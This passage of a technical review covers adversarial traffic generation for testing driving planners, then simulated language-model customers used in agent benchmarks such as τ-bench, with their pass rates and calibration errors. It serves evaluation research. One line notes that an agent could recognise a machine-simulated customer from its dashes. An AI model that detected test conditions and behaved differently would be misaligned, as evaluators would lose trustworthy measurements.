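| Lane-graph planner (rules) | 34.3% | 37.3% |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 26.9% | 50.7% |
| BITS (rules and learning) | 16.4% | 19.4% |

IDM did worst against the adversary, probably because it reacts only to cars in or near its own lane. But four of the five planners collided more often with the ordinary cars than with the adversary. Some planners may have swerved into a neighbouring car while avoiding the attack, which would be a useful fault to find. Others may have met ordinary simulated cars that drove badly. The collision totals don't separate these two cases. Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues acknowledge that the planner isn't at fault in some of the crashes, and that the adversary sometimes hits another car on its way to the target.

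### Adversaries trained to resemble human drivers

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, compare the adversary directly with a model of human driving. They first trained an imitation model by GAIL on recordings from a Californian motorway (the NGSIM data) and an intersection (INTERACTION). They then trained an adversary by reinforcement learning, with this reward at each step:

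$$R_t=\frac{d_0-d_t}{d_0}+c_t+0.02\times\frac{25-D_{\text{KL}}}{25}$$

Here d₀ is the adversary's starting distance from the tested car and d_t is its current distance. The term c_t is 1 if the adversary hits the tested car, −1 if it hits any other car, and 0 otherwise. The last fraction, which the researchers keep between 0 and 1, is higher when the adversary's choices are closer to those of the human model. An adversary that has closed the distance from 40 metres to 10 gets 0.75 for getting closer. If its divergence from the human model is 5, it gets only 0.016 for its similarity to that model.

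Even this small term changed the adversary's behaviour considerably. Across 2,000 motorway simulations, the adversary hit the tested car in 42.17% of runs, compared with 62.84% for one trained without the human model. Collisions with other cars fell from 9.09% to 5.79%. The adversary trained without the human model sometimes hit cars from behind at extreme speed, drove into their sides at right angles or hit them rear to rear. Hao and colleagues report that these types of crash disappeared when the human model was used. Their absence makes the motorway crashes more plausible, but right-angle crashes are common at junctions, so an adversary for city driving should probably still cause some.

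The adversary still doesn't drive like a person. It accelerated at up to 6.25 m/s², enough to reach 100 km/h in 4.4 seconds, while ordinary drivers in the same simulation stayed below 2.1 m/s² and the tested car could reach only 3 m/s². Without the human model, the adversary reached 10.58 m/s², more than the acceleration of gravity.

Hao and colleagues claim a 44% gain in efficiency on the motorway data. They measure efficiency as a weighted sum of the rewards for danger and human likeness, not as how fast the method finds crashes. At the intersection, the gain was 1%, and with equal weights the method would have scored about 12% lower than its rival.

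### Discouraging pointless collisions

An adversary can drive within human limits and still cause useless crashes, for instance by running into the back of a tested car that is driving normally. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AuthSim*, discourage this with a reward based on where the adversary is. They divide the road ahead of the tested car into three regions:

- In the danger region, the tested car can't avoid a crash even by braking as hard as possible at once, if the other car keeps its speed.
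- In the boundary region, it can avoid a crash by braking hard after a short reaction time.
- In the safety region, gentle braking is enough.

If the tested car is faster by Δv, brakes at up to b, and may still be accelerating at a during its reaction time ρ, the limits of the danger and boundary regions simplify to

$$d_{\text{danger}}=\frac{\Delta v^2}{2b},\qquad d_{\text{boundary}}=\Delta v\,\rho+\frac{a\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(\Delta v+a\rho)^2}{2b}$$

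AuthSim assumes braking of b = 4 m/s², acceleration of a = 2 m/s² and a response time of ρ = 0.3 s. For a tested car that is 10 m/s faster than the car ahead, the danger region covers the first 12.5 metres and the boundary region extends from there to 17.1 metres. The adversary's reward depends on how much of its vehicle overlaps each region and for how long. Hand-set weights favour staying in the boundary region over ramming or driving harmlessly.

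They generated 1,000 motorway scenarios with each of five methods, and counted a crash as valid if the tested car ran into another car. Three of the rival methods reward the adversary for a short time to collision, little time left to brake, or a need for hard braking to avoid a crash. The fourth is the naturalistic and adversarial environment described below. For crashes after a lane change, the last two columns give the average distance between the cars when the other car reached the lane marking, and the average time from then until impact.

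| Method | Crashes | Valid crashes | Distance at cut-in | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthSim | 287 | 270 | 7.22 m | 0.75 s |
| Time to collision | 290 | 222 | 4.63 m | 0.49 s |
| Required braking | 290 | 205 | 6.86 m | 0.59 s |
| Time to brake | 256 | 162 | 5.57 m | 0.63 s |
| Naturalistic and adversarial | 192 | 116 | 5.73 m | 0.53 s |

AuthSim's adversary rarely drives into the tested car, but many of the crashes the researchers define as valid may still have been unavoidable, and so not the tested car's fault. If the distance is the gap between bumpers, closing 7.22 metres in 0.75 seconds requires an average closing speed of 9.6 m/s. At that speed, the danger region in AuthSim's own formula extends to 11.6 metres, so the tested car would be unable to stop in time after an average cut-in. This conclusion depends on how the researchers measured the distance and whether the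 other car braked after changing lanes.

### Three tests of a failure

How useful an adversarial crash is to a developer depends on whether a person could have behaved like the simulated driver, whether the tested car could have avoided the crash, and how often such a crash would happen on a real road. Suppose the tested car is doing 25 m/s on a motorway. A car doing 15 m/s in the next lane pulls into its lane 14 metres ahead, and the tested car runs into it.

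Drivers do pull out in front of faster cars, usually because they misjudge the other car's speed or don't check the mirror. A tester can search recordings of real traffic for lane changes with a gap and closing speed similar to those in the simulation. The rest of the manoeuvre has to be plausible too. If the simulated driver pulls out and then brakes to a halt when the road ahead is empty, the combination may be far less likely than either action alone.

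Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, try to guarantee plausible behaviour from the start. They leave the driving to a learned traffic model and change only the other driver's destination. Bayesian optimisation, a search method, uses the results of earlier runs to choose the destinations most likely to bring the two cars close together. In 75 runs for each starting position, the planner being tested collided in 16% of runs when the other car started in front, 35% when it started in front and to the right, and 21% when it started behind. With random destinations, the rates were 0%, 12% and 3%.

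The crashes revealed that the planner wrongly assumed other cars would keep their lane and speed. As a result, it left too little room if the car ahead braked and didn't allow for a car overtaking from behind. The method makes implausible behaviour less likely, but Mondelli and colleagues acknowledge that changing destinations can't reproduce drivers who are drunk, distracted or panicking. It therefore leaves out many of the human mistakes that cause real crashes.

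If the tested car in the motorway crash can brake at 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 metres to lose the extra 10 m/s, plus 10 metres for every second it takes to react. It can avoid the crash if it reacts in half a second, because it then needs 11.25 metres, but a person who takes a full second needs 16.25 metres and can't. The crash therefore shows a fault in the tested car, even though many human drivers would also have crashed. If the gap had been only 5 metres, braking alone could not have prevented the crash once the lane change began. But the tested car might have avoided it by slowing down earlier, when the other car began to drift towards its lane, so a calculation that starts at the lane change can class an avoidable crash as unavoidable.

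In *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance of Highly Automated Vehicles*, Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) exclude scenarios with less than 0.2 seconds to a collision because they regard the crash as unavoidable. That limit is too low for most closing speeds. A car closing at 10 m/s with 0.2 seconds to a collision has to brake at 25 m/s² to avoid it. The car they tested could brake at 6 m/s² at most, which is enough only if the closing speed is below 2.4 m/s.

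The rest of their method avoids the question of who caused a crash. Their adversary gets the most reward for coming within 25 centimetres of the tested car, but loses reward if the two collide. They reasoned that a safer car would let the adversary drive more aggressively before a crash occurred. They tested two IDM cars, one with a standstill gap of 10 metres and one with 20, and no run ended in a crash. As they expected, the adversary learned to brake harder in front of the more cautious car. A tester can therefore compare two cars without causing collisions, although this comparison covered only simple car-following and a difference the researchers had built in.

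The simulated motorway crash would look the same however often it happened on real roads. Its real frequency depends on how often people pull out like this and how often the tested car then crashes. Suppose people do it once in every 2 million miles the tested car drives, and the car crashes one time in five. That adds 0.1 crashes per million miles, which is small compared with the human rate of about three per million in Michigan. If people do it once in every 20,000 miles, the same fault adds ten crashes per million miles, and the car is unfit for the road.

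### Changing only the critical moments

The naturalistic and adversarial driving environment measures this frequency while using adversarial behaviour. Each simulated driver normally follows a model of human behaviour fitted to driving data. When one of them could endanger the tested car, the simulator makes a dangerous manoeuvre much more likely than it is for human drivers. It then uses importance weighting to adjust each crash back to its frequency among human drivers.

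Changing behavior at only a few moments keeps the weights manageable. Suppose people would make a dangerous lane change at one critical moment in 10,000, and the test raises that to one in 100. Each critical moment then multiplies the run's weight by 0.01 if the lane change happens and by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01, if it doesn't. Ordinary moments leave the weight unchanged, so a long drive doesn't produce the enormous weights that come from changing every decision slightly.

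The simulator still has to know how much to raise the probability at each moment. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose it. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because almost every step is uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning uses only the critical steps, the ones at which the surrounding cars' choice of action affects the chance of a crash. Its estimate of how to change the policy π is

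$$\widehat{\nabla J}=\hat q(s,a)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,\mathbb{1}[s\text{ is critical}]$$

where q̂(s, a) estimates the future reward after action a in situation s. If every action leads to the same expected reward, the probabilities can change without making any difference, so the average contribution of that step is zero. Leaving it out removes noise but no information. As Mcity explains it, the method drops the long periods in which people behave responsibly and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues discarded 99.3% of the steps, and the network learned to cause crashes where ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

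To estimate a crash rate, the network shouldn't simply cause as many crashes as possible. Its reward is

$$r(x)=-\mathbb{1}[\text{crash}]\,W_\pi(x)\,W_b(x)$$

where W_π is the weight that run x would have under the policy being trained, and W_b its weight under the policy that collected the data. A crash with a large weight gets a large penalty because a few such crashes would make the estimate unstable. The network therefore learns to raise the probability of likely crashes, which lowers their weights. The data come from a separate, fixed policy that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. When Feng and colleagues let the network collect its own data, it could learn to avoid crashes that were hard to estimate, and the test reported too low a crash rate.

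The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. In the last two rows, a real car running Autoware drove around a track among virtual cars.

| Test | Naturalistic traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
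| Motorway track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000-fold |
| Mcity track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000-fold |

In the two-lane simulation, the tested car crashed in about 1 in 300 runs before weighting, roughly 20,000 times as often as in naturalistic traffic. After weighting, the overall crash rate, crash types and impact speeds matched the naturalistic results to within the precision of the test. For the track tests, Feng and colleagues simplified the human drivers to randomised versions of IDM and a lane-changing rule. The largest reductions therefore apply to simpler traffic than that in the motorway simulations.

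As with any importance weighting, the estimate is unbiased if every crash that human drivers could have can still happen in the test. The network meets this condition because it can't set the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre to zero or one, and the other manoeuvres keep the relative proportions they have in human driving. If the simulator fails to recognise a critical moment, the drivers behave naturally there. The estimate is still right on average, but crashes that begin at such moments are as rare as in real traffic, so a test of a few thousand runs will probably contain none. This explains the missed crashes in the overtaking test by Yang, Bai and colleagues, whose stand-in for the tested car was too cautious.

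Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only that the accelerated test gives the same average result as the naturalistic simulation, which may still differ from a real road. If the simulated drivers make a mistake half as often as people do, both tests will underestimate the resulting crashes by half. Acceleration reduces the testing needed for a precise estimate, but it can't replace calibrating the simulated drivers against crash records.

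### One unrealistic population for another

Critics object that adversarial tests replace overly careful drivers with overly dangerous ones. Zhu and colleagues describe such tests as biased towards rare unsafe cases, and Mondelli and colleagues write that the tests compromise realism. The objection is correct when the tests are used to estimate risk, unless the tester can weight the results. The same rule-based planner crashed in 43% of nuScenes scenes against Safe-Sim and 18% against DiffScene, and neither figure measures how often it would crash in real traffic.

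Finding faults doesn't require realistic frequencies, since one plausible and avoidable crash is enough. But this doesn't justify ranking planners by how often an adversary makes them crash. A planner with one common weakness that the adversary finds easily could rank below a planner with several rarer weaknesses.

The reply also doesn't justify fixing every crash that an adversary finds, because a car that kept clear of every vehicle capable of ramming it would hardly ever merge. A test without crashes doesn't show that a car has no faults either, since the search may have been weak. The planner that Mondelli and colleagues tested never hit the car in front when destinations were random, but it did so in 16% of runs under a better search.

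### Training against adversaries

Developers can also use adversarial agents to train a driving policy, and then test whether it copes better with rare events. ADV-0 does this in scenes converted from Waymo's recordings, alternating between two steps:

1. A traffic model proposes several paths for another car. The program estimates how much reward the driving policy would get against each one, and favours the paths that leave it with the least. It also trains the traffic model to propose more paths of this kind, while keeping it close to its original behaviour.
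2. The driving policy trains against the chosen paths by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The adversary tries to lower the policy's whole reward, including progress and comfort, so it can also expose failures other than collisions, such as a car stalling at a junction.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* compares four kinds of training. CAT and SAGE are other systems that generate attacks. The table gives the share of test scenes in which the trained policy crashed, averaged over six learning algorithms.

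| Training traffic | Replayed traffic | CAT's attacks | SAGE's attacks | Average of five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 24.0% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 27.9% |
| Simple rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 28.7% |
| Replayed traffic only | 20.9% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 32.0% |

Policies trained with ADV-0 handled CAT's attacks better than policies trained on those attacks. The ADV-0 policies also crashed less in replayed traffic, so the benefit wasn't limited to one type of attacker. The crash rates of two existing planners also fell, PlanTF's from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%.

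The paper also gives a mathematical guarantee that links performance against the adversary to performance on real roads:

$$J_{\text{real}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\gamma\sqrt2\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{KL}}]}$$

J is the expected total reward, V_max is the largest possible value of a situation, γ is the discount on future rewards, and the divergence measures how far the adversary has moved from the original traffic model. With a common discount of 0.99, the factor before the square root is about 140 times V_max. A small divergence of 0.01 lowers the guaranteed reward by 14 times V_max, so the guarantee is of no practical use. It also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model.

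Tests on rare events from real recordings provide better evidence. These scenes involved very short times to collision, hard braking or unusual paths, and no adversary had created them. When the surrounding traffic could react, policies trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of the scenes, compared with 83% for policies trained with CAT and 90% for those trained on replayed traffic. Training against adversaries therefore seems to help with dangerous situations that people caused, although these policies still crash far too often to drive on a road.

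## Simulated users in tests of language-model agents

A customer-service agent that runs on a language model may fail because a customer is vague, changes their mind or gives the wrong order number. Developers usually test such agents with a second language model playing the customer, because testing with people is slow and expensive. Nobody gives this simulated customer a collision penalty or a safety filter, but the model's maker trained it to be helpful, polite and harmless, and it may keep those habits when it plays someone who is none of these things.

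### A customer-service test, step by step

τ-bench, a widely used test from the AI company Sierra, has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, reproduce several of the shop tasks. In one of them, a customer wants to swap a desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, have the difference put on a gift card, and know how much money will come back. The test runs like this:

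1. The simulated user receives an instruction that describes who it is and what it wants. The agent doesn't see this instruction.
2. The agent receives the shop's written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the shop's database.
3. The simulated user opens the conversation.
4. The agent replies or uses a tool, for example to look up the order or find the cheapest lamp.
5. The two take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation.
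6. A program compares the final database with the single correct result and searches the agent's messages for the refund amount. The agent passes only if both are right.

The result depends on the simulated user as well as the agent. If the simulated user forgets to mention the gift card, the agent may refund the money another way and fail, although it did everything the user asked. Some tasks are also faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks includes only 26 of the 50, because the others had wrong answer keys, unclear instructions or similar faults.

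Sierra has extended the test twice. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have to change settings on their own phones. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with spoken conversations and questions the agent has to research in a collection of documents. Harbor's *tau3 bench* listing gives 375 tasks across airline, retail, telecom and banking. The simulated users are still fairly simple. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an AI system can build a customer-service agent from scratch, acknowledges that its users have fixed requirements and "simplified conversational behavior".

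### Does safety training make simulated users too nice?

The most direct evidence comes from fiction. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had language models play 800 characters from novels, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other language models marked each performance for departures from the character's personality. The score was

$$S=5-0.5\,D-0.1\,D_m+0.15\,T$$

where D is the total of all deductions, D_m the largest single one, and T the number of turns the character speaks. A character with ten turns and two deductions of 4 points scores 5 − 4 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 2.1.

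The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the models had trouble with ordinary selfishness as well as with evil. In one scene, a manipulative queen tries to charm her way into a rival's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had the characters shout insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, kept the scene a battle of wits.

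Few customers are malicious, but some lie to get a refund, so an agent that handles refunds has to notice when a plausible story doesn't fit the order history. If a simulated customer who is supposed to lie convincingly gets angry instead, the test measures how the agent handles rudeness.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after that training. Their other evidence is mixed. Claude models, which they describe as strongly safety-aligned, ranked in the middle and lower part of the villain table, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked below all of them. The models also lost more points on loyal heroes (3.43 on average) than on cruel villains (3.33), and it is not obvious why safety training would make a model worse at playing loyal characters.

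### The same tasks with people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated user with 451 paid volunteers. Three groups of people worked through all 165 tasks, each person playing the customer described in the instruction. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the user.

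Politeness markers such as "please" and "thanks" appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's messages and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing one customer typed only those two items. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered "Sure!" and gave both in a full sentence. GPT-4o finished returning an air purifier in three turns, while the person needed eight and at one point couldn't say which order it was.

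The person and the simulated user also reacted differently to mistakes. When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had open.

The agent passed 63.6% of the time with people. It passed more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time. The figure for people has a margin of error of about four points if we treat the 495 conversations as independent, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap. We would expect this pattern from the masking argument, that a cooperative partner makes up for the agent's weaknesses.

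The comparison may understate the difference, because the volunteers had the same complete, accurate instructions as the models, whereas a real customer has to work out what went wrong and find the order number. Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen out conversations in which people played their part badly.

### Errors in both directions

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users can make a task look harder as well as easier. They ran each of the 115 shop tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and user, and picked three tasks for each possible number of passes, from zero to five. They gave these 18 tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups and four tasks per person.

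By design, the agent's average pass rate with simulated users on the 18 tasks was 50%. With Americans it was 45.2%, which looks like a small difference. But on the tasks that the agent had never passed with simulated users, it passed 30.8% of the time with Americans. On those it had passed 60% of the time, it passed only 39.0%. To keep such errors from cancelling out, both studies use a calibration error,

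$$E=\sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\big|$$

where s_i is the pass rate on tasks of difficulty i and w_i is the share of tasks or conversations at that difficulty. For the two groups of tasks just mentioned, the differences are 30.8 and 21.0 points, an average of 25.9. Over all six groups, the error was 15.1 points.

The result for the hardest tasks is weaker than it looks, because an agent that passes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row. Tasks selected for five failures will therefore include some that the agent failed through bad luck, and those will look easier in any later test, whoever plays the user. Bad luck explains less well why the pass rate on tasks selected at 60% fell to 39% with people. The agent passed about 68% of all the shop tasks, so its pass rate on the selected tasks should have stayed near 60% or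 risen. With only three tasks in each group, though, one odd task could account for much of the drop.

Changing the model that plays the user can also change the result. With GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 tasks, the pass rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the user and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched user models between two tests could mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent.

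### Human-like conversation and accurate results

Zhou and colleagues also combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. It averages six parts: communication style, how the user gives out information, how it asks for clarification, how it reacts to errors, how closely its ratings of the agent match people's, and how closely the agent's pass rate does. For the first four, they compare the frequency M of a behaviour in the model with its frequency H in people:

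$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o's politeness, at 49.0% against 15.3%, gets 48 out of 100, and its rate of short messages gets 7.

A high index doesn't guarantee an accurate test result:

| Simulated user | Similarity index | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One group of people against the others | 92.7 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 points |
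| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9 | 8.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 points |
| HumanLike-7B | 59.8 | 22.0 points |

As simulated users, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted the agent's pass rate with people about as well as one group of people predicted it for another, although their conversation was much less human than GPT-5.1's. Zhou and colleagues don't explain this, but two kinds of error may have offset each other. A simulated user makes the task easier by giving clear information and harder by making mistakes that people wouldn't. Errors offset each other in a similar way in the earlier worked example, where the hesitant drivers' unnatural crashes replaced the natural ones.

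Barres and colleagues found many such mistakes when they had two reviewers read each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both the user and the agent. The simulated user made an error, such as contradicting its instructions, in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. In 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones, the error made the task impossible to complete, even for a perfect agent.

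### When the customer is the one who fails

The pass rate with people is an imperfect standard, because people also depart from the script. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was responsible:

| Responsible for the failure | Conversations with simulated users | Conversations with people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 22 | 11 |
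| The user alone | 18 | 28 |
| Both of them | 1 | 5 |
| Something else | 4 | 1 |

A developer who had only the simulated conversations would spend most of their time correcting the agent's own mistakes. The conversations with people suggest a different priority, such as having the agent check that it has understood the whole request.

Some of the failures with human users may come from the experiment, though, because volunteers can overlook a line in their instructions and real customers have no instructions. Zhou and colleagues asked their volunteers whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, the volunteers judged 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as passes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. τ-bench and the volunteers therefore disagreed on nearly half of all conversations. Part of the drop from 77.8% to 63.6% may reflect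 volunteers who forgot an instruction but were still satisfied.

Simulated users are no better at judging the service. After reading the same conversations, GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than the volunteers did, by 55% of the scale, and rated it 18% higher overall. It was slightly stricter than the volunteers about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Asking the model to behave differently

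The easiest remedy is to change the simulated user's instructions. Seshadri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use polite phrases no more than once or twice in a conversation. The agent's pass rate on the 18 tasks fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three runs out of 90, which could easily be chance. The calibration error fell by four to six points for Indian and Kenyan participants and for speakers of African American English, but rose by 2.4 points for white Americans who speak standard English and by one point for Nigerians.

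They also gave the simulated user a name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The error fell by 7.9 points for Indians, hardly changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. The simulated conversations showed no obvious national features, so it isn't clear what the names changed.

Zhou and colleagues tried a fuller persona on 50 tasks. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. The figures are percentages of the user's messages, except in the second row, which gives the percentage of the user's words that came in the first two messages.

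| Behaviour | People | Standard instructions | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite phrases | 11.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| Words in first two messages | 32.0 | 43.0 | 38.0 |
| Expressions of doubt | 6.0 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| Words of emotion or frustration | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Changes of approach | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7 | 59.0 | 73.0 |

The persona was less polite and less forthcoming at the start, as people are, but it exaggerated doubt and showed less frustration despite the instruction. Overall similarity fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. (The dashes are harmless in themselves, but an agent could use them to recognise that its customer is a machine.)

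The table also shows that people expressed emotion in only 1.3% of messages on these tasks, exactly as often as the model did with its standard instructions. This weakens a common criticism, made by Zhou and colleagues, that simulated users lack realistic frustration. The rate may be low because volunteers have little reason to get upset about an imaginary air purifier. Real customers might be angrier, but neither study can measure that.

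Personas affect the result in other tests as well. Barres and colleagues wrote two for the telecom tasks: a patient office administrator who knows how to use a phone, and a retired librarian who is easily flustered and finds technical terms confusing. Agents did better with the administrator. When the simulated user had no persona, agents did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so a developer can't assume that the default user is easy to work with.

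### Models trained to act as users

Another approach is to train a model specifically to play users or sound human. Zhou and colleagues tested four such models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters. Their similarity scores ranged from 46.9 to 67.2, all below the 69.5 of Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size. HumanLike-7B, a specially trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 59.8, so the extra training seems to have made it worse at simulating a customer.

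The agent's pass rate was lower with each of the four models than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models were bad at following a complicated role. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. If they are right, the lower pass rates are not a sign of realism, even though people also make the test harder than most simulated users do.

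This doesn't rule out the method, because nobody had trained these models on people doing τ-bench tasks. Zhou and colleagues kept their own 451 volunteers' conversations out of training to serve as an independent standard. They suggest training on one set of human conversations and testing the result with different people and tasks.

### Difficult users by design

The simulated users in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) are the furthest from ordinary politeness. The paper draws on marketing research and logs of real chatbot conversations to define four kinds of difficult customer. One asks for things the agent can't provide, one wanders off the subject, one gets impatient, and one sends very short or unfinished messages ("I want to res").

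One model writes a cooperative message for the simulated customer and other programs then alter it, so staying in character doesn't depend on a single model. These programs might add a remark about the customer's hobbies, cut the sentence short or replace a polite reply with a complaint. An impatient customer becomes more likely to lose its temper with each delay or failure, and stays hostile once it has. Another program tracks which facts the customer has given and makes sure that it eventually gives them all.

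The table shows the pass rates of five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks, each run four times.

| Agent | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Off the subject | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5% | 41.7% | 39.5% | 45.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4% | 36.8% | 32.3% | 37.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9% | 26.6% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8% | 18.5% | 14.7% | 17.8% | 16.4% |
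| GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Customers who wandered off the subject lowered every agent's performance the most. Impatience and incomplete messages made no measurable difference to GPT-4.1-mini, and Qwen3-30B scored two points higher with incomplete messages, a difference that could be due to chance. Politeness may therefore matter less to the result than whether the customer keeps to the task. All five agents apologised much more to impatient customers. Shim and colleagues suggest that the apologies used up some of the 30 steps allowed in each conversation and provoked further complaints.

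Describing the difficult behaviour in the simulated user's instructions had much less effect than altering its messages. On MultiWOZ, a set of travel and restaurant bookings, GPT-4.1-mini passed 93.5% of tasks with a cooperative user that ran on instructions alone. When the instructions told the user to stray from the subject and send incomplete messages, the rate fell to 87.6%. With the altered messages, it fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. Nine human judges compared the two kinds of difficult user and found the altered messages more realistic about 70% of the time. They compared only simulations, so the result doesn't show that either kind resembles real customers.

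Shim and colleagues also discarded and reran any conversation in which the customer failed to pass on all the necessary information, so even the rude and distracting customers eventually supply it. This makes it fair to blame the agent for a failure, but it excludes customers who forget part of their request, and Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that such customers are common.

As with adversarial drivers, the results help developers find faults but don't give a failure rate, because every customer in a test has the same difficult habit. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a similar test, τ-Trait, that varies traits such as impatience. To estimate a failure rate, a developer would need to know how many real customers are impatient and how strongly they show it.

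Difficult users can also help in training. Shim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It then passed 91.6% of booking tasks with cooperative customers but 61.2% when customers asked for impossible things. Training on a mixture that included all four kinds of difficult customer raised these figures to 93.5% and 85.7%. The same simulator was used for training and testing, so part of the gain may come from the model learning the simulator's particular patterns.

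### Tying the user to a device

Barres and colleagues chose reliability over variety. In their telecom tasks, the simulated user has a simulated phone and 30 tools for checking and changing it. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the user checks the phone and reports what it finds, so it can't invent an answer. The share of conversations in which the simulated user made an error fell to 16%, and the share with an error that made the task impossible fell to 6%. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), the part of τ³-bench that involves searching documents, also bases the user's behaviour on the current state of the simulated environment.

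The phone made the test harder. GPT-4.1's pass rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the user than when it controlled every tool itself, and the pass rate of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, was 25 points lower. Much of the difficulty evidently came from explaining each step to a cooperative user.

The case for this design resembles Cornelisse and colleagues' argument for reliable simulated drivers, which is that failures are easier to interpret when the simulated person does what the designer intended. It also has the same drawback, because the simulated user operates the phone only when the agent asks, whereas a real customer might press the wrong button or restart the phone out of frustration. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't explicitly model the gap in understanding between an expert and a beginner.

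### Checking the results with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area. A hundred human conversations would measure a pass rate near 64% to within about nine points. That sample is large enough to reveal a gap like the 14 points they found, but too small to show which of two similar agents is better.

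We don't yet know whether testing with simulated users ranks agents in the wrong order, because both studies tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only with simulated users. The driving results suggest that the ranking is most likely to change when one system depends more than another on a cooperative partner.

The choice of human testers also affects how accurate a simulated user appears. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent passed 50.6% of the time with white Americans who speak standard English and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly speak African American English. Among those over 55, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. The simulated user's prediction error was 11.7 points for the standard English speakers and 20.3 for the African American English speakers.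 Recruiting only standard English speakers would have made the simulation look more accurate than it is for everyone else.

Researchers also use language models as patients in tests of medical diagnosis, where a human patient may leave out a symptom from embarrassment or because it seems unimportant. Zhou and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, and say that each field needs its own comparison with people.

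## How realistic a sandbox must be for an AI evaluation

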